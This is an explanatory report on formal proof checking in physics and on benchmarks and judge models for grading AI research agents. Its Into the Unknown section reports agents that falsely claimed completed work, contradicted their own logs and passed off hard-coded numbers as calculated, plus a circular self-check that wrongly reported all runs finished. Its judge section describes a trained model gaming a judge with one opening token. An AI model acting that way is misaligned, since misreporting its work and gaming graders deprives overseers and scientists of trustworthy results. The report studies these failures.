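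A statement can also look like physics but have almost no content. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exercise that asks for a proof that an object starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance proportional to the square of the time t. A careless translation defines the distance as ½at² and then proves that the distance equals ½at². Lean accepts this, even though it skips the derivation, which is the whole exercise. A faithful translation starts with an unknown position x(t), assumes that its acceleration is a and that its position and speed are zero at the start, and derives x(t) = ½at².

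Yin and colleagues found a subtler fault in an existing benchmark of quantum algorithms. The task was to prove that an error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of steps in the calculation. This requires a single constant K such that f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The formal version allowed a different K for each m, so any error satisfies it. For example, if the error stays at 100, K = 1,000 works for m = 10 and K = 100,000 works for m = 1,000.

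Models are better at writing proofs than at avoiding such faults. Krippendorf and colleagues explain that a model gets feedback from Lean on whether its proof works, but there is no such feedback on whether a definition is the right one. They also warn that AI systems now produce large collections of Lean code whose definitions no person has checked.

One remedy is to prove many simple facts that a definition should satisfy, such as that doubling a particle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. These facts check a definition the way tests check a program, and have the same limits. Another remedy is to ask the paper's author whether the formal statement matches what they meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the phrase in the original paper that it translates, and marks assumptions that appear nowhere in the text. Authors can then check the statement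 without reading the proof. On a paper about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two, neither of them a main result.

Physicists have been building a shared library of checked definitions and theorems, Physlib, by merging two earlier projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. It covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum information, quantum field theory and string theory. Separately, a team of physicists and mathematicians used AI coding assistants to construct a quantum field in Lean and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The particles of this field don't interact, which makes it far simpler than the fields of real particle physics.

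To build the AxQM benchmark, Yin and colleagues at Axiomatic AI, a company that develops formalisation tools, extracted 687 theorems, examples, exercises and problems from a standard textbook on quantum computing. They formalised 505 of them. The other 182 included essay questions, graphs to plot, intuitive arguments, numerical calculations and statements about infinite-dimensional systems. The share formalised would probably be lower in most other fields of physics, because most of the book's mathematics is linear algebra, which Lean's libraries cover well. Models only have to prove AxQM's 1,019 formal statements, so the benchmark does not test whether they can write the statements themselves.

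### An error in a published theorem

Formalisation has already exposed a mistake in a widely cited physics paper. In the Standard Model, a single Higgs field gives other particles their mass. A popular extension has two Higgs fields, whose potential energy must have a lower limit, or it could fall without end. In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a condition that was supposed to determine exactly when such a limit exists. Tooby-Smith found that their result was false while trying to add it to Physlib, as described in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026).

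The potential can be written as

V = sJ₂(k) + s²J₄(k)

where s is a positive number for the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. The 2006 condition requires that, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. For any single k, this does give the potential a floor. If J₄ is positive, the s² term dominates as the fields grow. If J₄ is zero, the potential never drops below zero. But stability requires one floor for all k, and the condition doesn't guarantee that.

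Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Set k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ for a small angle θ. The lowest value of V as s varies is then

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −1/(4 tan²(θ/2))

This is about −33 at 10 degrees, −3,280 at 1 degree and −328,000 at a tenth of a degree. At exactly zero degrees the potential is zero. The potential therefore has a lower bound at each angle, but no single lower bound holds for all angles.

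The mistake has the same logical form as the one in the benchmark of quantum algorithms, where each m could have its own K. Lean can catch the mistake in the 2006 paper because it was in the argument, but it accepted the one in the benchmark because that was in the statement.

Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work, because the error concerns potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists use only the s² term. He is more worried because he had picked the paper thinking an error unlikely, and it was one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalise. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that one can go undiscovered through twenty years of citations. The formalisation involved no extensive use of AI. He wrote and checked the definitions himself, which gives some assurance that the theorem he refuted was the one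 in the paper.

### Approximations and methods without proofs

Many physical arguments rest on approximations. The usual formula for a pendulum replaces sin θ with θ, although the two are equal only when θ is zero. A formal version can include a bound on the error. For a positive angle in radians, sin θ and θ differ by at most θ³/6, which is less than 0.0002 when θ = 0.1. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that formalisation would make physicists write down such bounds, which they often leave out.

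For other methods, nobody knows a suitable error bound. Yin and colleagues use the example of the standard theory of superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. The theory assumes that electrons effectively attract one another, and it considers only a simplified class of states. Physicists have good but not rigorous arguments for the attraction, and only a partial justification for the simplification. Once they accept both assumptions, they can rigorously derive the temperature at which resistance disappears.

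A Lean theorem can therefore have the form "if these assumptions hold, this temperature follows". This is useful because it separates what physicists have proved from what they assume. But most of the evidence for the assumptions is experimental, and Lean can't check it. Similarly, physicists trust much of quantum field theory because its predictions agree with measurements, although many of its calculations have no rigorous formulation to give to a proof checker.

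### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer science already studies mathematical objects, so proof checkers work there much as they do in mathematics. The field's best-known open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. It is easy to check that 300 people on a social network are all friends with each other, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a group. "Efficiently" is defined exactly to mean that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

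Even this definition doesn't capture everything people want to know. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P might equal NP because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI settled an algebraic counterpart of the question, known as VP versus VNP. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

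- determinant = ad − bc
- permanent = ad + bc

For a table with n rows, both formulas have n! terms, which is already more than 3.6 million when n = 10. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in about n³ steps. Leslie Valiant asked in the 1970s whether the permanent has any comparable shortcut, and the new proofs show that it has none. According to Fortnow's account on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's paper proves that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about

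2^((log n)^(4/3))

steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. A power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), taking logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), a factor that outgrows any fixed k.

Lean accepted Anthropic's proof, and in this case that settles nearly everything about correctness. The theorem depends on a few short, standard definitions, such as those of the permanent and of a sequence of additions and multiplications. A specialist can check these against a textbook and leave the long argument to Lean. No approximation needs justifying, and no experiment could contradict the result. But the theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, as Fortnow stresses, because real computers manipulate individual bits and can do more than add and multiply.

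Researchers may also not know what to make of a proof after it has been checked. A leading programme for attacking the problem had relied for years on advanced algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost none, and Fortnow writes that he can't say what this means for the programme's future. In a partly fictional conversation on the same blog, he admits that he hasn't read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and has trouble getting excited about reading AI-assisted proofs at all. He says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems.

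In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

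Fortnow recommends similar proposals for hiring, made by a group of professors in the field. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones, and would examine how well the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at the blackboard. Lean can't grade that talk, so the listeners have to follow the mathematics themselves, ask questions the candidate hasn't rehearsed, and judge the answers.

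## How is research graded when it has no single right answer?

A research project rarely comes with a reference answer. Two good physicists can study the same question with different methods, report different quantities, and both deserve publication. If the question is new, nobody yet knows what a good answer contains. Researchers who test AI systems on such projects therefore grade the work in other ways. Some compare it with research that a person has already finished. Others list conditions that any acceptable paper must meet, ask an expert to read the result, or measure how much the system improved on an existing method.

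The choice of test matters a great deal. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86% of the problems in one test and produced no acceptable paper in another.

### Finished research as the key

Reproducing a published paper is the research task most like an ordinary exam, because graders can compare the agent's results with the published ones. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks of this kind, including PRBench, which has 30 physics tasks. The agent receives the paper and tries to obtain its results, and graders mark the attempt with a rubric that experts helped to write. But the paper already sets the question and much of the method, so the test leaves out a large part of research. A faithful reproduction also repeats any mistakes in the paper. For example, an agent that faithfully reproduced the 2006 paper on two Higgs fields would reproduce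 a false theorem.

The research part of *FrontierScience* (2026) has 60 tasks, 20 of them in physics. In each, the model gets a problem but no paper, and a judge model marks its answer out of 10 using an expert's rubric. The judge must follow the rubric even if, by its own assessment, the rubric is wrong and the answer is correct. This stops the judge from replacing the expert's opinion with its own, but it gives the rubric the weaknesses of an answer key. If a rubric awards 3 of its 10 points for using a particular approximation, a model that solves the problem exactly, without the approximation, can't get more than 7.

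### A hidden result and a rubric

FrontierPhysics also relies on finished research but hides it from the agent. Forty-two physicists wrote its 56 tasks from their own projects, each of which took at least two weeks. The agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor would give at the start of a project. It then has up to ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, do the work, and hand in a set of numbers and a paper.

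In one task, a laser shines on a row of strontium atoms. Two neighbouring atoms can't easily be excited at the same time, so as the laser's frequency changes, the row switches from a disordered state to one in which every second atom is excited. The agent must find the frequency at which a very long row switches, but its simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. The agent therefore has to measure how the atoms interact, build a model from the measurements, simulate rows of up to about 30 atoms, and extrapolate to a very long row.

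The extrapolation is easy to get wrong. Physicists multiply the strength of the pattern in a row of L atoms by a factor that makes the result independent of L at the transition. The usual factor is L^(1/8), but for a row with free ends it should be sin(π/(L+2))^(−1/8). Between 7 and 11 atoms, the first factor grows by 5.8% and the second by 4.6%, so using the wrong one shifts the estimated frequency. One of the hidden numerical checks covers this pair of lengths.

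The grading has three stages.

1. A program compares the agent's numbers with hidden reference values. Every number must fall within a tolerance.
2. A judge model, which can also inspect the agent's code and logs, decides whether the work meets each blocker, a kind of criterion that You and colleagues borrowed from FrontierCode. In the atom task, one blocker is understanding which family of phase transitions this one belongs to.
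3. The judge gives each remaining criterion 0, 1 or 2 marks. The task's author has given each a weight from 1 to 10. In the atom task, the quality of the extrapolation has weight 8 and the use of literature in the paper has weight 2.

If the work fails any numerical check or blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 100 × sum of (weight × marks) / (2 × sum of weights)

The total weight is multiplied by 2 because 2 is the highest mark for each criterion. Suppose three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and the paper gets marks of 2, 1 and 0. The top of the fraction is 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 13 and the bottom is 2 × 10 = 20, so the score is 100 × 13/20 = 65.

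You et al. tested 22 models, some of them in two settings, with three runs per task. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of runs that passed and the average score.

| Model | Passed numerical checks | Also passed every blocker | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
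| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The best result was 46 of 168 runs, or 27.4%. The blockers clearly measure something that numerical correctness does not. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right about as often as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but about three-quarters of its numerically correct runs failed a blocker, compared with 40% of Opus 5.5's.

The weighted criteria, by contrast, make almost no difference. The average score of the runs that passed is the overall average divided by the pass rate, which is about 95 for Opus 5.5 (26.0/0.274) and 94 for GPT-6 Astra. A paper that clears the blockers therefore gets nearly full marks on the weighted criteria, and the 65 in the worked example would be unusually low. Perhaps these papers really are good. You et al. also had the judge grade the physicists' own papers and manuscripts for 33 tasks, using the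 criteria that apply to a written paper, and those averaged 96.2%. But if nearly every passing paper gets about 95, the score can't be used to distinguish competent papers from outstanding ones.

Flawed tests have often caused low scores in physics, so You and colleagues had each task's author read the logs of GPT-6 Astra's three runs. A second group of physicists then checked the authors' reports. They found that nine of the 143 failed runs (6%) had failed unfairly. Counting these as passes raises the model's success rate across the reviewed runs from 14.9% to 20.2%. (The team also repaired some tasks, and the table uses the results after repairs.) By contrast, Ansari and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the failures they reviewed to faulty questions or graders. You and colleagues' tasks had been through more checks, including at least three trial runs each, in which reviewers looked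 for unfair rejections. But the authors were judging their own tasks, and they may be slower than an outsider to call one ambiguous.

The doubt matters most for the 26% of failures that they attributed to not following instructions. The brief for the atom task includes the statement "we work in a nearest-neighbor-Rydberg-blockade regime". The author meant this as a cue to simplify the model or to discard some measurements, and GPT-6 Astra missed it in all three runs. CritPt's makers tried to state every convention in the question, whereas FrontierPhysics's reviewers checked that the brief left out whatever a competent researcher should know or work out. Leaving this out makes the test more like research, but a model may then fail because it missed a hint that only the author finds obvious. Giving the same briefs to physicists from neighbouring fields would help to show how many failures have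 this cause.

The most common problem was a lack of rigour, which appeared in 48% of the failures. In a typical case, an agent checks its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check can't expose the mistake. In 34% of failures, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what matters. For example, an agent listing sources of error left out the natural decay of excited atoms, which a specialist would have considered at once. Outright mistakes in the physics were less common than either of these problems.

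### Conditions for research that nobody has done

FrontierPhysics can contain only questions that someone has already answered. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted open questions for *Into the Unknown*. Scientists can't give the right answer to an open question, but they can often say what requirements any acceptable answer must meet.

They recruited ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, and collected 15 of their papers. For each paper, a scientist proposed a follow-up that would be worth publishing if done well. Some follow-ups aim to improve a number, such as how fast a method can reconstruct an unknown function from measurements. About half are exploratory. For example, one is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, and the agent must decide for itself what experiment would answer that.

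The scientist also set out the conditions the follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent turned these into a draft rubric, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. The conditions fall into three groups.

- **Integrity** concerns whether a reader can trust the work. The numbers in the paper must match the logs, for example, and the code must do what the paper describes.
- **Completeness** concerns whether the agent has handed in everything it was told to, such as a plan with a time stamp from before the experiments.
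- **Sufficiency** concerns whether the work reaches the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

The agents saw all the conditions in advance. They also had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, computers chosen with the scientists' advice, and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team restarted it up to five times. A judge model graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if the judge marked it as met at least three times.

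None of the 135 papers, 15 from each of nine agents, met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. The judge found invented results in only two, where the paper presented numbers fixed in the code as calculated. It found 90 in which the paper and code didn't match, 85 with numbers that contradicted the logs, and 68 that claimed work the agent hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. A mismatch may be careless, but a false claim of completed work is serious in any field.

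The table shows how five of the agents did. The second column covers completeness and sufficiency together.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers meeting all integrity conditions | Papers meeting at least 90% of sufficiency conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
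| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The same papers from GPT-6 Astra can thus score 84% or 0%, depending on whether each condition counts separately or a paper must meet all of them. A long list of conditions makes a perfect paper unlikely. If a paper has a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 conditions, and these chances are independent, it will meet all 30 about 21% of the time. At 84% per condition, it will do so about 0.5% of the time. Faults tend to cluster in the same papers, which makes perfect papers more common than this, but zero in 15 attempts is still unsurprising.

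The strict rule is right for some conditions, since a paper with one invented result is untrustworthy even if its other results are sound. The rule is less convincing when applied to paperwork. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 papers, but few journals would insist on some of these items, such as a log for every repetition of a training run. The agents had been told to supply them, so leaving them out is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't necessarily make the science bad. Eighty-three papers missed the scientific targets, so the other 52 presumably reached them and failed for other reasons.

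Nobody has shown that the conditions can all be met. A working program can prove that a software specification can be satisfied, but an open research problem has no such proof. The scientists believed that their follow-ups would be publishable if done well, but a new method may be no better than the old one. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues call this giving up too early, and they may be right, but it could also be an honest report that the idea doesn't work. No one has done the research that would settle the question.

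In a less ambiguous case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but, by mistake, scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that it had finished, but the program used the schedule instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found checks that were too lenient in 58, much like the circular checks in FrontierPhysics.

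### Asking the people who know the question

A list of conditions can't cover everything that makes a paper good or bad. Scientists usually judge papers by peer review, and some AI companies and researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, a workshop reviewed three manuscripts written by one system, AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Conference reviews are a noisy measure, however. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An AI system can also produce papers cheaply. If each has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20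 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that was finished but not yet public, then had the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

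They did this with two papers. One was about the "personas" of language models (the characters a model can adopt) and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become unreliable when new data differ from the data they started with, and the task was to design a detector for such changes. On each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments.

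| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing crashing machines. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to fail at this work.

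The agents went wrong in interpreting their experiments. The detector agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, mostly after tests on artificial data. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since the failure of six signals doesn't rule out a seventh. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent changed direction later, despite repeated feedback from its own AI reviewers that its paper wasn't good enough. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

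An expert's overall verdict avoids the problem of long checklists, because a reviewer can forgive a missing log file if the idea is good. But the verdict also depends on the reviewer's preferences. Both reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work, and both had already answered the research question in their own way. A reviewer who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. In this case the faults were basic enough that other specialists would probably have agreed, which could be tested by showing them the papers without saying who wrote each one. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

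Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and Opus 4.8 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same faults. That agent found real data to test its ideas on, but it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. The setup may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had no result worth publishing.

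### Measuring an improvement

Some research has no single right answer but still has a number to improve. For instance, many different programs can reconstruct an image from noisy measurements, and a grader can rank them by how close they come to the true image. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes tasks of this sort. Each task comes with two results for comparison, one from a simple method that uses no knowledge of the field and one from a published expert method. The gap between them shows how much the expert's knowledge improves the result.

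The Research Entrance Exam is a similar benchmark. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) describes its 100 problems, which come from active research in 23 fields. Each comes with a working program, and the agent has up to 12 hours to improve it. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), hidden tests then score the final version. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both overtook the experts within two hours.

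This remarkable result would be useful to many scientists, but beating an expert's solution is different from doing the expert's research. The expert may have designed a method for many situations, whereas the agent could spend 12 hours fitting its program to one. Xuan found that the best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already known in the field. Somebody else had also chosen the problem, decided what to measure, and written the starting program.

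The FrontierCS 2 benchmark applies the same idea to computer science. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's makers at Berkeley took the code behind 48 published papers and deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

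### Why one model scores 86% and 0%

Most of these tests have been run on Opus 5.5, so differences between models can't explain why its scores vary. The table also includes *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering and scientific computing tasks.

| Test | What counts | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| REE | Beating an expert solution | 86% |
| FrontierCS 2 | Beating the authors' deleted code | 58% |
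| FrontierPhysics, numbers only | Passing every numerical check | 46% |
| OWE-Bench | Average progress from a baseline to an estimated ceiling | 42% |
| FrontierPhysics, in full | Passing every check and blocker | 27% |
| Into the Unknown, relaxed | Meeting 90% of the sufficiency conditions | 20% |
| Into the Unknown, in full | Meeting every condition | 0% |

Part of the spread comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a program starts at 70% accuracy, an expert version reaches 80%, and the estimated ceiling is 95%. An agent that reaches 81% gets full credit in a test like REE because it beat the expert. On a scale like OWE-Bench's, it gets 44% because it covered 11 of the 25 points between the start and the ceiling. If the ceiling were 85%, the same work would get 73%. Opus 5.5 scored 42% on OWE-Bench, but it beat the baseline on every task in at least one of eight attempts, so a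 rule that gave full credit for any improvement in the best attempt would have given it 100%.

Requiring everything to be right at once explains most of the zero score in Into the Unknown, but less of the gap between REE and FrontierPhysics. Without blockers, Opus 5.5's score on FrontierPhysics would rise from 27% to 46%, closing 18 of the 59 points between the two tests. The numerical checks must also all pass, so the same requirement may explain some of the other 40 points.

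Scores also depend on the tasks. REE and FrontierCS 2 both reward a model for beating a human solution, but Opus 5.5's scores on them differ by 28 points, more than chance would easily produce with this many problems. The agent started from a complete program in REE, while in FrontierCS 2 it had less time, no internet access and a program with its central part missing.

Feedback is probably the most important difference between the tasks. An agent improving a program can run it after each change, measure whether the result got better, and try another idea if it didn't. An agent looking for the critical frequency of a row of atoms has no such measurement, so it has to judge for itself whether its answer is right. The logs from FrontierPhysics and Into the Unknown show that agents are bad at this. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly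 observe that AI companies have used agents productively to make their systems more efficient, where success is easy to measure.

Strict rules therefore make the weakness look worse than it is, but they don't create it. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers without using a long checklist, though an older model had written those papers. Into the Unknown used a relaxed standard, and the best agent still met the scientists' bar for success in only 4 of 15 papers.

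Into the Unknown could show more directly how much feedback matters, because some of its follow-ups aim to improve a number and others are exploratory. The agents, working conditions and judge are the same for both. If the agents met a much larger share of the sufficiency conditions on the follow-ups that aim to improve a number, the scoring rule could hardly explain the difference.

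## How far can a language model be trusted as the grader?

Judge models do two jobs in the tests described so far. In the physics audit, a judge model compared final answers with the corrected key. In FrontierPhysics and Into the Unknown, judge models read whole papers and decided whether they were good enough. A patient expert can usually settle whether two answers are equivalent, but the quality of a paper depends partly on what the reader values. A model that compares answers well may therefore still be bad at judging papers.

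### Deciding whether two answers match

When a language model grades a response against a reference answer, the prompt typically contains the question, the reference answer and the response, with an instruction to return "correct" or "incorrect". A general-purpose model can do this, but several groups have trained smaller models specifically for the task.

The judge in *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first finds the final answer in a long response that may contain several candidates, then checks whether it equals the reference once both are written in the same notation, algebraic form and units. The researchers collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, using two different prompts, and people also labelled every response in the test sets. All the judges trained on this data were more than 95% accurate overall, even on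 benchmarks not used in training.

That average covers multiple choice, classification, short answers in words, and mathematics, which here includes physics. A judge needs little skill to see that "B" matches "B", so it can have a high average and still be much less accurate on formulas. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves such easily graded questions out of its test of judges. The test has 500 responses in each of five subjects, including some correct answers deliberately rewritten in an equivalent form. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge classified correctly and the average length of its output in tokens (words or pieces of words).

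| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 491 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 385 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 110 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 61.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 73.8 | 4,601 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 1 |

Physics was the hardest subject for all 18 judges in the study. On physics, xVerify did little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

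xVerify's 44% error rate in physics applies to a selected set of responses, not to ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues had five language models grade a much larger collection and kept the responses on which the models disagreed most, which removed the easy cases. The test also lacks the hardest cases, because it includes only responses on which the human experts fully agreed. The experts would probably have disagreed about a response like the one to the honeycomb problem, where −8 and −2 can both be right. The lead of SCI-Verifier, the judge that Zheng and colleagues trained, may also come partly from training examples from the same collection.

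xVerify returns its verdict immediately, while SCI-Verifier first writes a short argument. Zheng and colleagues found that general-purpose models also judged more accurately when they reasoned first. This makes sense for physics, where the judge may need to convert a unit or rearrange a formula. But longer reasoning isn't always better, as Qwen3-235B wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-oss-120B and was less accurate in every subject.

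### Accepting an answer that isn't there

Judge models can also accept a response that contains no answer, as the one trained by Huang and colleagues did with a lone "{". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge. The model being trained ended up writing only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge consistently accepted it. The judge had the reference answer in its prompt, so it only had to notice that the response had no answer to compare.

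Tests like those of Chen and Zheng would hardly reveal this weakness, because a model trying to answer a question rarely submits only the word "Solution". A judge can therefore be 95% accurate on ordinary responses and still accept nearly all responses that contain no answer.

Retraining judges on extra examples made them much harder to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also recommends using mid-sized judges, leaving the question out of the prompt where possible, and being cautious about asking the judge to reason first. A plausible explanation is that a capable judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its solution matches the reference, and fails to check the response. The advice on reasoning need not contradict Zheng and colleagues, who measured accuracy on real attempts. Reasoning may well help a judge recognise an unusual form of the right answer, but also give it more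 opportunity to supply an answer that the response lacks.

### Grading papers against a rubric

A judge needs more than a reference answer to grade open work. The judge in FrontierPhysics, GPT-5.6 Sol, can open all the agent's files and run commands. The judge in Into the Unknown works similarly, and explains its grade for each condition in writing, citing the evidence.

You et al. attribute eight of GPT-6 Astra's nine unfair failures on FrontierPhysics to task design, such as an unclear instruction or an overly strict tolerance, and only one to the judge. In that case, software that reads text from a PDF had apparently dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy.

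One error in 168 runs overstates the judge's reliability, because its verdict mattered only in the roughly 53 runs that had passed the numerical checks. In about 20 other runs, the physicists who audited the runs also noted mistakes by the tests or the judge that didn't change the outcome. In one task, the judge overlooked measurements the agent had made, and in another it penalised the agent for writing code before a detailed plan, which nobody had asked for. The task authors were also mainly explaining why runs had failed, which is a poor way to find work that the judge wrongly passed.

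The judge's high marks for the physicists' own papers suggest that it isn't too harsh on good work. This evidence is limited, because each physicist wrote the rubric with that research in mind, and a judge that gave everyone full marks would have scored the papers even higher. The blockers are more informative. At least one blocker applied to the physicist's paper in 19 tasks, and in three of those the paper failed one. GPT-6 Astra passed all three of its runs on one of these three tasks, about the spectra of a chain of magnetic particles. On another, about controlling light with holograms, the audit labelled all three runs as unfair failures. In both cases the grading seems more likely to be at fault than the physicist.

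Lee and colleagues compared the judge for Into the Unknown with experts more directly. They sent scientists anonymous AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers and asked three questions about each. They split the replies into individual criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the judge's verdict matched the scientist's.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, where covered |
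|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal it was set? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all the scientists' criticisms that the grading reproduced, which was 78% for weaknesses and only 48% for quality and impact. In one case, the scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The judge rated the discussion as substantive because it included detailed comparisons with several established methods. The scientist accepted that the comparisons were there, but the paper didn't use them to explain the reasons for the new method.

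This test mainly detects a judge that is too lenient, because a judge that failed every paper on every condition would match the scientists on every weakness the rubric covered. It would be useful to know how often the judge failed a paper on something the scientist considered fine, especially as it failed most of the papers on integrity.

### Does a judge favour its own family?

Companies that build AI models also build most of the judges, so a judge often grades its own output or that of a closely related model. To test whether this affects the grades, You et al. had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade runs from their first round of testing. The table shows how many runs each judge marked as passing.

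| Runs by | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by Opus 5.5 | Passed by Sol alone | Passed by Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 26 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 44 | 1 | 8 |

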